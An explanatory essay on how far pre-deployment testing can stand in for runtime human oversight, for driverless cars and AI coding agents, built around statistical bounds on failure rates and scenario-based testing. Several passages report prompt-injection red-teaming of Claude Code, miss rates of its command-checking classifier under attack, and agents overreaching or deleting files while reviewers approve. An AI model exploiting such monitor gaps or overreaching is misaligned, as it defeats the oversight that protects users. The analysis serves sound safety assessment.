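# What inspecting a model before deployment can and cannot establish without human oversight at run time

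## What is inspected before deployment, and what changes when no human watches each decision?

Pre-deployment inspection is everything a developer does before release to learn how a system will behave, including tests, simulation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and, for AI models, examination of the internals. Runtime human oversight means that, after release, a person watches each decision as the system makes it and can stop or correct it. For a long time, engineers tested automation such as autopilots and cruise control before release, and a pilot or driver then supervised it in use. Driverless taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and many people let AI agents work unattended. These agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Without a person watching,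 confidence that the next decision will be safe has to come from what the developer learned before release and from automatic safeguards, which also need inspecting.

Cars are the older and better documented case. Their inspection starts on paper. In a study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, analysts at the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, took each function of an automated lane-centering system and asked what would happen if it failed, acted too strongly or steered the wrong way. They rated the resulting hazards and outlined tests in which an engineer injects a fault, such as a false sensor reading, and checks that the car reaches a safe state. Engineers then test the car's driving in simulators, on closed proving grounds and on public roads. They can let the car accumulate miles and respond to whatever it meets, or they can stage scenarios, which are specified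 sequences of events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the industry's preference for staged scenarios to the cost and risk of driving the millions or billions of miles that the other method needs.

The nearest thing to a validation report for an AI agent is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests required by the company's own risk policy, tests of hacking skill, and a broad "alignment assessment" of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Some developers also search a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) for patterns that accompany deception or rule-breaking. Outside firms also stage attacks. In July 2026, one of them,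 Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) ten times each on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. With the agent's automatic checks switched on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models.

### Who is watching, and when

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. In the strict sense, a person approves each action before it happens, as when a coding agent asks to run a command and the developer clicks yes or no. This is the strongest form of control and the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping when requests arrive quickly. A person "on the loop" lets the system act and steps in when something looks wrong, as a driver does when using lane centering. This saves time but depends on the person's attention, which fades. A person "over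 the loop" reviews performance afterwards and learns of individual harms late.

Remote assistance, common in driverless taxis, fits none of these names well. The vehicle sends a question to a person elsewhere, who may answer wrongly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in which a remote assistant did so. Approving and watching count as runtime human oversight, but answering on request does not, because nobody sees the decisions that the software makes without requesting help, and a review afterwards can only prevent the same mistake from happening again.

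Even a person who reviews the decisions sees only some of what matters. Someone who approves an agent's plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, and someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Long tasks make the problem worse because agents produce streams of small, low-stakes actions with no obvious point for a person to make a decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) focuses on this difficulty.

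SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which gives carmakers a standard vocabulary for the human's job, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important contrast is between Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road throughout. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within restricted areas or conditions, and if something breaks, it must bring itself to a safe stop without relying on a driver to take over. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on notice. The levels describe the role that the design gives to the human, whether or not the human performs it, so a driver who neglects the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver in SAE's terms.

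For agents, researchers have proposed a similar ladder of user roles, running from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, piloted it for a survey of developers but dropped it because participants found the options hard to interpret. Whether the agent asks before it acts is a simpler setting and matters more in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions in this widely used product start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some time bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier automatically checks each command, blocks those it rates as dangerous and lets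 the rest run without a prompt. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

A session with the checks bypassed resembles Level 4 in that nobody has to watch. The other half of Level 4 is missing. The designer of a Level 4 car restricts where it may drive and builds in a safe stop, whereas a user who turns off the prompts changes the human's role with one setting, and the agent is no more reliable a second later than it was before. Plenty of users do go on watching. Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% followed the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. (The sample came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid panel, so the percentages describe these developers and not the profession.)

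### Four kinds of claim

Whether inspecting a model before deployment can replace a person watching each decision depends on what the inspection has to show. "We tested it and it is safe" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | A driving example | An agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the system can fail in a certain way | The car can overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing at night | The agent can obey an instruction hidden in a web page |
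| Rate: the system fails less often than some figure, under stated conditions of use | On this city's streets the car causes fewer than one injury per million miles | On this shop's refund requests the agent pays out wrongly fewer than once in 10,000 |
| Coverage: testers have tried every kind of situation on a list | The car has driven every listed junction type by day, by night and in rain | The agent has used every one of its tools under every permission setting |
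| Absence: the system never behaves in a certain way | The car never runs a red light | The agent never deletes a file that the user did not mention |

Red-teaming is productive because a single successful attack proves that a model can be made to fail. Finding no successful attack is much weaker evidence that none exists. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes safety evaluations as giving only a lower bound on risk, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do. Zero successes in 720 injection attempts puts an upper bound on how often those 72 attacks work on those models, but it does not establish that no attack works. Testing alone could establish that only if testers tried every possible case, and they cannot come close with a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to the diversity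 of uses, which makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way of failing.

Coverage claims are more reassuring than they should be. Zhao and colleagues stress that completing a list of test situations does not tell a tester how likely the car is to crash in the next situation it meets. Estimating that likelihood also requires knowing how often each situation comes up.

Two concepts carry this information. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to work; in driving its name is the operational design domain. For a car it might be the streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h, outside snow and flooding. For an agent it might be refund requests in English, for one shop, up to $200. The operational profile adds frequencies. It is a probability distribution over the situations inside the domain: one junction in a hundred has roadworks,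 say, or one refund request in 5,000 contains a hidden instruction. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of real use and the system fails in it with probability $f_i$, the overall failure rate is

$$\theta = \sum_i p_i f_i .$$

Suppose a car fails at one in 100,000 ordinary junctions and one in 1,000 junctions with roadworks. If 1% of junctions have roadworks, it fails about twice per 100,000 junctions. If that share rises to 10%, it fails about eleven times. The failure rate established before the change no longer holds, even though the software is the same and the car is still within its operating domain. Statistical assessments usually assume that the mix of conditions stays the same. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each decision as an independent draw from a stable operational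 profile. They acknowledge that this is approximate at best, since each decision a car makes affects the next.

Tests on hand-picked attacks are not based on an operational profile, the mix of inputs a system receives in use. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier in Claude Code, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks before repairs and 7% after. Anthropic rightly warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate in real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

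### What the human contributes to the evidence

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer who sees every decision catches 90% of these errors. Harm then occurs once in 10,000 decisions. To keep harm at that rate without the reviewer, the developer must show through inspection before deployment that the agent itself makes a harmful error no more than once in 10,000 decisions. In general, if the agent's error rate is $e$ and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of errors, harm occurs at the rate $e(1-c)$, so without the reviewer the agent's error rate must be lower by a factor of $1/(1-c)$. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes roughly ten times as much failure-free testing.

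The 90% catch rate applies to one reviewer and one agent's errors, and it may not hold if the agent improves. If developers fix the mistakes that are easy to spot, the remaining ones are harder to find, and the reviewer catches a smaller share.

Records from supervised use can also mislead, because ten thousand harmless decisions made under review are evidence about the agent and the reviewer together. Assessing the agent alone requires counting each correction as a failure, much as some studies of driverless cars count disengagements, when a safety driver takes over. Agent users seldom keep the necessary records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

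Car safety engineering sets less strict requirements for a malfunction when people can compensate for it. ISO 26262, the main standard for hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics, rates each hazard on how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. The last scale, called controllability, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). The three ratings together set an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. For a malfunction that could kill, in a situation that occurs all the time, the level is B if a driver could easily correct it, C if most drivers normally could, and D if nobody could. For Level 4 and Level 5 automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals,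 the Volpe Center's analysts assumed C3 throughout.

The same analysts did not rely on the driver at Level 2 either. They rated every hazard twice, once with an engaged driver and once with an inattentive one, and treated inattention as foreseeable misuse. They had evidence from simulator studies, in which drivers who had spent less than an hour with automation took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. At 100 km/h, a car travels 22 to 42 metres in that extra time.

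Reviewers of agents seem to do even worse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewer in the calculation above catches 13.6% of errors instead of 90%, an agent that errs once in 1,000 decisions causes harm about once in 1,160. Removing that reviewer would raise the rate only slightly, to once in 1,000.

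Anthropic sells the automatic check that the comparison favours. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so developers guarding a live database might do better, though the evidence gives little reason to count on it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overreached.

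The prompts cause some of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, where the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Users do reject proposals when they have something they can judge. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests.

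Better prompts may not be enough, though. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As the machine does more, the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, leaving the operator least prepared when needed. They still regard checks during operation as indispensable, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and they want developers to design these checks around what people can actually attend to.

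Anthropic hands the checking to a software classifier, which blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. At that rate, harm in the worked example would fall to about once in 9,100 decisions, close to the result with the imagined 90% reviewer. But the 89% was measured on one set of planted commands, and a developer who replaces the person with the classifier must also establish by inspection how often it misses in real use. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

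## How much failure-free testing would show that serious failures are rare?

If a system fails each trial independently with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without failing, so a failure-free test of that length is poor evidence that failures are any rarer than that. A system that fails three times as often has only a 5% chance of passing the same test.

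Testers turn this into a bound by asking how high the failure rate would have to be for a clean record to come as a surprise. If a surprise is something with a 5% chance, then

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$. This means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ also depends on what the tester knew about the system beforehand, so it need not be 95%. Requiring 99% confidence only raises the 3 to 4.6, and a single failure during the test raises it to 4.7 at 95% confidence. Rarity has a larger effect on the number of trials needed, because showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

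An agent that completes a million test tasks without a serious error may still make up to three such errors per million tasks. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it could make anywhere from zero to 30 serious errors daily. Ruling out more than one error a day on average takes 30 million clean test runs, and ruling out more than one a year takes about 11 billion. In general, a developer who wants to promise no more than one expected failure over some period needs three clean test runs for every task in that period.

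The same million runs give a small user much more assurance. A shop whose agent handles 100 refund requests a day could expect, at worst, one serious error in about nine years.

### How many miles?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known version of this calculation for cars. It starts from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

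A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer can therefore expect to pass only if the car is much safer than the standard requires. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Since real cars will have fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive before anyone could estimate their death rate, rather than only bound it from above. At 95% confidence, observing $x$ deaths gives the rate to within a fraction of about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. An estimate good to 20% therefore takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Testing before release can't provide this estimate, because the test would have to continue until about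 96 people had died.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is harder still. If their true death rate is 20% lower, a test of 5 billion miles has an even chance of producing a statistically significant result, and a test of 11 billion miles has an 80% chance. If it is only 5% lower, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

The table gives the mileages for three kinds of event, all at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets. If the cars really are 20% better, the mileages in the last row would give an 80% chance of showing it.

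| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of a thousand cars could drive any of the mileages needed for injuries and crashes within a year, but it would need 40 years to estimate the death rate. So road testing can show whether a car has more ordinary crashes than human drivers long before it can show whether it causes more deaths. Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic because they are based on a known, fixed human rate. That rate had been higher in 1994, at 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car that is safer than the drivers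 of one decade may not be safer than those of the next.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Aviation had faced this problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for critical equipment in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and an aircraft has many of these systems.

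In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With a single copy running, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

They then examined two ways around the problem. One was to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive bugs. Extrapolating a straight line through the logarithms of those figures suggests the program would reach the airliner standard after 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

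The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would, and later experiments had similar results. Without independence, we have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as much testing as before. Multiplying an agent's error rate by the miss rate of the classifier that checks its commands also assumes independence, but the agent's actual errors may be the ones the classifier tends to miss.

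Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service and can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing cover as many inputs as the system would receive in the 1.14 million years. The small shop's refund agent fits this exception, but flight control software, with ten or more inputs a second, and an agent with 10 million tasks a day do not.

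Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who begins with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing. Even odds of a billion further hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who wants those odds for a million hours but can test for only a thousand must in effect believe, before the test begins, that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

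Their debugging data show diminishing returns from testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up first and engineers remove them, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

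A development method's past successes provide only limited evidence that its next project will succeed. If the method has met its target in all of $n$ earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or about 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, and to add separate safety mechanisms where they needed greater reliability.

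Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main argument but noted that cheap simulation had made very large tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, which other writers had assumed they did, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. As testing gets cheaper, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the judging of results are reliable. This matters a great deal for agents, because a developer can run a million tasks but cannot have people read a million transcripts, so another program usually grades them. If the grader detects only half of all serious errors, a million runs with no detected errors bound the rate at 6 per million instead of 3. If it never detects a certain kind of error, the million runs put no bound on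 the rate of that kind.

### Counting what the engineers already know

The main reply to these results is that engineers already know something about a car before they test it. They have simulated it and reviewed its design, and they may have verified a simple backup system that can stop it. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior distribution), and each failure-free trial then shifts probability towards the lower rates. But with few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and engineers can seldom justify an exact shape.

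Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to specify less of their prior belief. In the version presented in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor makes one main statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

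For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts all the probability on two rates. The 90% sits exactly on the engineering goal, $\varepsilon$, which is the worst rate that still meets it. The other 10% sits just above $p$, the rate that the assessor hopes to rule out, because a car that only narrowly misses the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to expose. If $\theta$ is the confidence before the test, then after $n$ clean miles the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

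$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

With 90% confidence at the start, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. (That was still more than three times the distance Waymo had driven by then.) With only 10% confidence at the start, it needs 476 million. Solving the formula for 95% confidence at the end shows where the saving comes from:

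$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test miles, and one who is 90% confident needs comparatively few. In this example, the method requires as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's when the assessor starts at about 50% confidence.

Prior confidence that the car meets its goal, $\varepsilon$, saves no testing when the claimed rate is close to that goal. Even at 90% prior confidence, ruling out a rate less than about a third above $\varepsilon$ takes more miles than the plain $3/n$ calculation. No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor gave no reason to think the car could be better than its goal. After a single death, showing a rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles with this approach, compared with 1.15 billion under a conventional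 prior that treats every rate as equally likely.

The same calculation applies to an agent. Suppose a developer is 90% confident before testing that an agent deletes the wrong files at most once in 100 million tasks, and wants to claim that it does so at most once in a million. About 750,000 failure-free runs would be enough, compared with 3 million under the $3/n$ rule. This result depends on the 90% confidence being justified. Zhao and colleagues expect such confidence to come mostly from safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary means. An agent can have a similar safeguard, such as an operating system that blocks deletions outside one folder. It is harder to see what would justify 90% confidence before testing for an error that no fixed rule can recognise, such as paying a refund on a false but convincing story.

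### When cautious assessors are not cautious enough

The method guarantees the worst case only for the question the assessor asks. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that a prior that is pessimistic about one claim need not be pessimistic about another. In August 2026 they found a practical consequence concerning how much detail the failure records contain.

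Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Some records give the type of each failure, while others show only that the monitor failed. As long as there are no failures, both kinds of record support the same claim.

After the first failure, the results depend on whether the records show the type of error. Suppose they show that the monitor missed a danger, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never does this. On the most pessimistic reading, the monitor is then not a good one, so confidence drops to zero and no amount of further clean operation restores it. If the assessor can argue that even a good monitor occasionally makes each type of error, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one of the paper's cases, recovery takes about ten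 trillion further clean decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with untyped records would require. That second assessor ends up overconfident despite using a cautious method, because the untyped records don't show that the failure was a missed danger.

These magnitudes come from extreme priors and illustrative targets, so they don't justify applying the factor of a thousand to a real car. The useful results are the direction of the error and the remedy. When the failure types are unknown, the assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures into types and keep the lowest. For an agent, "three failures in 100,000 tasks" could mean three needless refusals or three deleted databases, so whoever keeps the log should record the type of each failure.

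### Independent trials, a stable profile, an unchanged system

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. If the 720 failed prompt injections against Claude Code were independent, they would bound the success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4%. If an attack that fails once always fails, the ten tries at each attack count as one, and the resulting 72 trials give a looser bound of about 4%. Even that bound holds only if the 72 attacks are a random sample of those that people will try. Similarly, a million test tasks built from 1,000 templates could amount to only 1,000 independent trials. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first with the number of failure-free trials but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions.

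The trials must also match the operational profile, the mix of tasks in real use. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 involves a situation missing from the test set, and that the agent always fails in it. The agent could still complete a million test runs without failure, but at 10 million real tasks a day it would fail 1,000 times a day rather than 30.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car needs when it moves to a new city. Suppose the car has driven the required 69 million failure-free miles in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, those miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million failure-free miles in the second city. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor had a strong reason to believe that the car met its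 goal in the first city but has only the weaker belief that the second is probably no more dangerous.

A new version of the software needs the same amount of failure-free testing, even if the only change is a repair, because the calculation assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures afterwards gives confidence that it did none. A record of steady improvement does not show that the latest version is reliable, because an upward trend can include updates that made the system worse. If a developer repairs an agent after every failed task and reruns the same million tasks until all of them pass, the result is good evidence that those particular faults are gone. However, the bound of 3 failures per million does not apply to the final run, because the developer chose the repairs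 to pass those tasks, so they are not a million fresh trials.

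## Can testing chosen scenarios replace miles on the road?

If developers must log hundreds of millions of failure-free miles and every software update restarts the count, they will never finish. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer rejected mileage testing as uneconomic for highly automated cars and proposed testing them in chosen situations instead. Most motorway miles are uneventful, and a car may drive a thousand of them without meeting a driver who cuts in too close, whereas a tester with a simulator can stage that event a thousand times in a day.

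### From a sentence to a test

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words that engineers from different specialties can discuss, such as "another car cuts in ahead of the car under test." A simulator needs a more precise description, so engineers rewrite the scenario in stages. An abstract scenario expresses it in a formal, machine-readable vocabulary, as two cars in neighbouring lanes, one of which moves into the other's lane. A logical scenario adds parameters, such as the two speeds, and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter so that the simulator can run it. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) writes a logical scenario as a set of pairs $(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])$, and a concrete one picks a value $x_i$ between $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each parameter $\psi_i$.

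The cut-in is one of three critical scenarios in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the United Nations rules for approving systems that take over lane keeping and speed control from the driver. In the other two, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane or brakes hard. A cut-in's main parameters are the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the speed at which the other car moves sideways. The regulation's example simulations run the car under test at 20 to 60 km/h. The count below uses that range and plausible ranges for the other parameters.

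| Parameter | Range | Step | Values | Values with half the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 20–60 km/h | 10 km/h | 5 | 9 |
| Speed of the other car | 10–50 km/h | 10 km/h | 5 | 9 |
| Gap | 5–50 m | 5 m | 10 | 19 |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 4 | 7 |
| Concrete tests | | | 1,000 | 10,773 |

Under the regulation, testers can add conditions such as road friction, curvature and lighting. Four road surfaces, five curvatures and five kinds of light would multiply either total by 100, taking the finer total past a million. At ten runs an hour on a proving ground, the original 1,000 tests take 100 hours, but a million would take 12 years without a break, so most of this testing has to happen in simulators. All these tests cover a single-sentence requirement, and European approval rules also call for tests of other situations, such as turns,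 crossing pedestrians and cyclists, motorway entries and toll stations, according to DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a guide from the French transport ministry.

*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) explains that Regulation 157 describes its tests in words and lets the testing body choose the parameter values. But the pass criteria apply to every combination of values in which the system is designed to work, so a handful of test runs has to represent them all.

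The choice of parameters used to describe a scenario can affect test results as much as the values given to them. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) used 362 cut-ins that drones had filmed on German motorways. None had come close to a crash, so the researchers simulated each with ten different starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, for 3,620 runs in all. They then repeated the runs with the recorded path of the car cutting in reduced to a few parameters. The regulation's version assumes that this car holds a constant speed. Adding its acceleration brought the results closer to those from the recordings. Treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly produced false alarms, because the car under test had less time to react.

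In the braking scenario, most of the errors were missed failures, which are the dangerous kind. Simulations with the regulation's parameters missed many failures that occurred when the leading car braked as it had in the recording. Testing the parameters in smaller steps would not have exposed these failures, because the simplified description left out whatever caused them.

The pass mark is also uncertain. Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid the collisions that a competent, careful human driver could avoid, and it offers two models of that driver. In 4,820 braking simulations, de Gelder and Op den Camp's version of one model crashed 1,303 times and their version of the other crashed 15 times.

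### What full coverage leaves open

A tester with a list of scenarios can stop after completing all of them or a chosen share. For continuous parameters, *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) measures coverage as the share of a total volume that testers have verified, where the total is the product of the widths of all the parameter ranges. Such measures depend on how finely the tester divides the ranges. The same 1,000 cut-in tests in the table cover 100% of the coarse grid but 9% of the finer one.

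Passing at the grid points supports a claim about the cases in between only if the car's behaviour changes smoothly. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, doubt that testers can assume this of a car that uses machine learning to interpret its sensors, because tiny changes in the input can make such software misclassify an object. A car that brakes in time at 30 km/h and at 40 may still misread the scene at 35. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a demonstration that a grid can miss cases more critical than any it includes. A fine enough grid soon requires too many tests. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that matching the evidence from a full mileage test would take about ten times as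 many scenarios as developers could feasibly simulate.

Even a completed list gives no failure rate without an operational profile. The rate the developer needs is the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use, which Zhao and colleagues call the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs. It is again the sum $\sum_i p_i f_i$, with the operating domain divided into $n$ classes, one for each logical scenario. Testing from a list provides evidence about the failure probabilities $f_i$, but not about the shares $p_i$ that make up the operational profile.

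Suppose the car passes 999 of the 1,000 cut-in tests. In the one it fails, it is travelling at 60 km/h and crashes into a car that moves in 5 metres ahead at 10 km/h. Its failure rate in real cut-ins depends on how often they resemble that test, so it may be far from the 0.1% measured in testing. If one real cut-in in 10 million resembles the test, the failure rate is about one in 10 million. On a road where slow queues form beside a moving lane, one cut-in in 500 might resemble it, and the rate would be 0.2%.

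Even a perfect score does not establish how often the car would fail on the road. A single pass in a class rules out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95% for that class. The coverage figure is also the same whether the class makes up a tenth of real cut-ins or a millionth.

### When more repairs barely change the risk

Testers who concentrate on difficult situations may well find more faults. That does not have to make the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. (Littlewood and Strigini gave a share of about a third for such faults in some large systems. The argument works with either figure.)

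A program might have sixty bugs that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average, and one bug that causes a failure once every 5 years. The sixty together cause $60/5{,}000 = 0.012$ failures a year, and the other one causes 0.2. Finding and fixing all sixty would reduce the failure rate by 6%, while fixing only the other one would reduce it by 94%.

The arithmetic weights all failures equally, though, and a 5,000-year bug that kills someone may be worth fixing before a 5-year bug that scrapes a bumper. Even a 5,000-year bug would cause an average of two failures a year in a fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock.

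### When each kind of testing wins

Software engineers debated this question long before driverless taxis. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, contrasted debug testing, in which testers look for faults, with operational testing, in which they give the program each kind of input as often as it would occur in real use and wait for failures. They found little proof that most firms were right to rely on debug testing. The paper compared the methods by how reliable the program was after repairs, rather than by how many faults each method found. Zhao and colleagues apply the same model to cars, with mileage as the operational test.

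Suppose a car has one fault, which makes it fail in a share $q$ of real scenarios, and suppose that one observed failure leads to a complete repair that creates no new faults. After $t$ scenarios met at random on the road, the expected remaining probability of failure is

$$q(1-q)^t .$$

If the tester instead runs $t_i$ chosen scenarios from each class $i$, and each has a chance $d_i$ of exposing the fault, it is

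$$q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i} .$$

When the fault is equally likely to show up in every class, the chosen scenarios do better than ordinary driving only if they trigger it more often. Testers with good intuitions about what is hard for the car will manage that, but bad intuitions could make the tests worse than ordinary driving.

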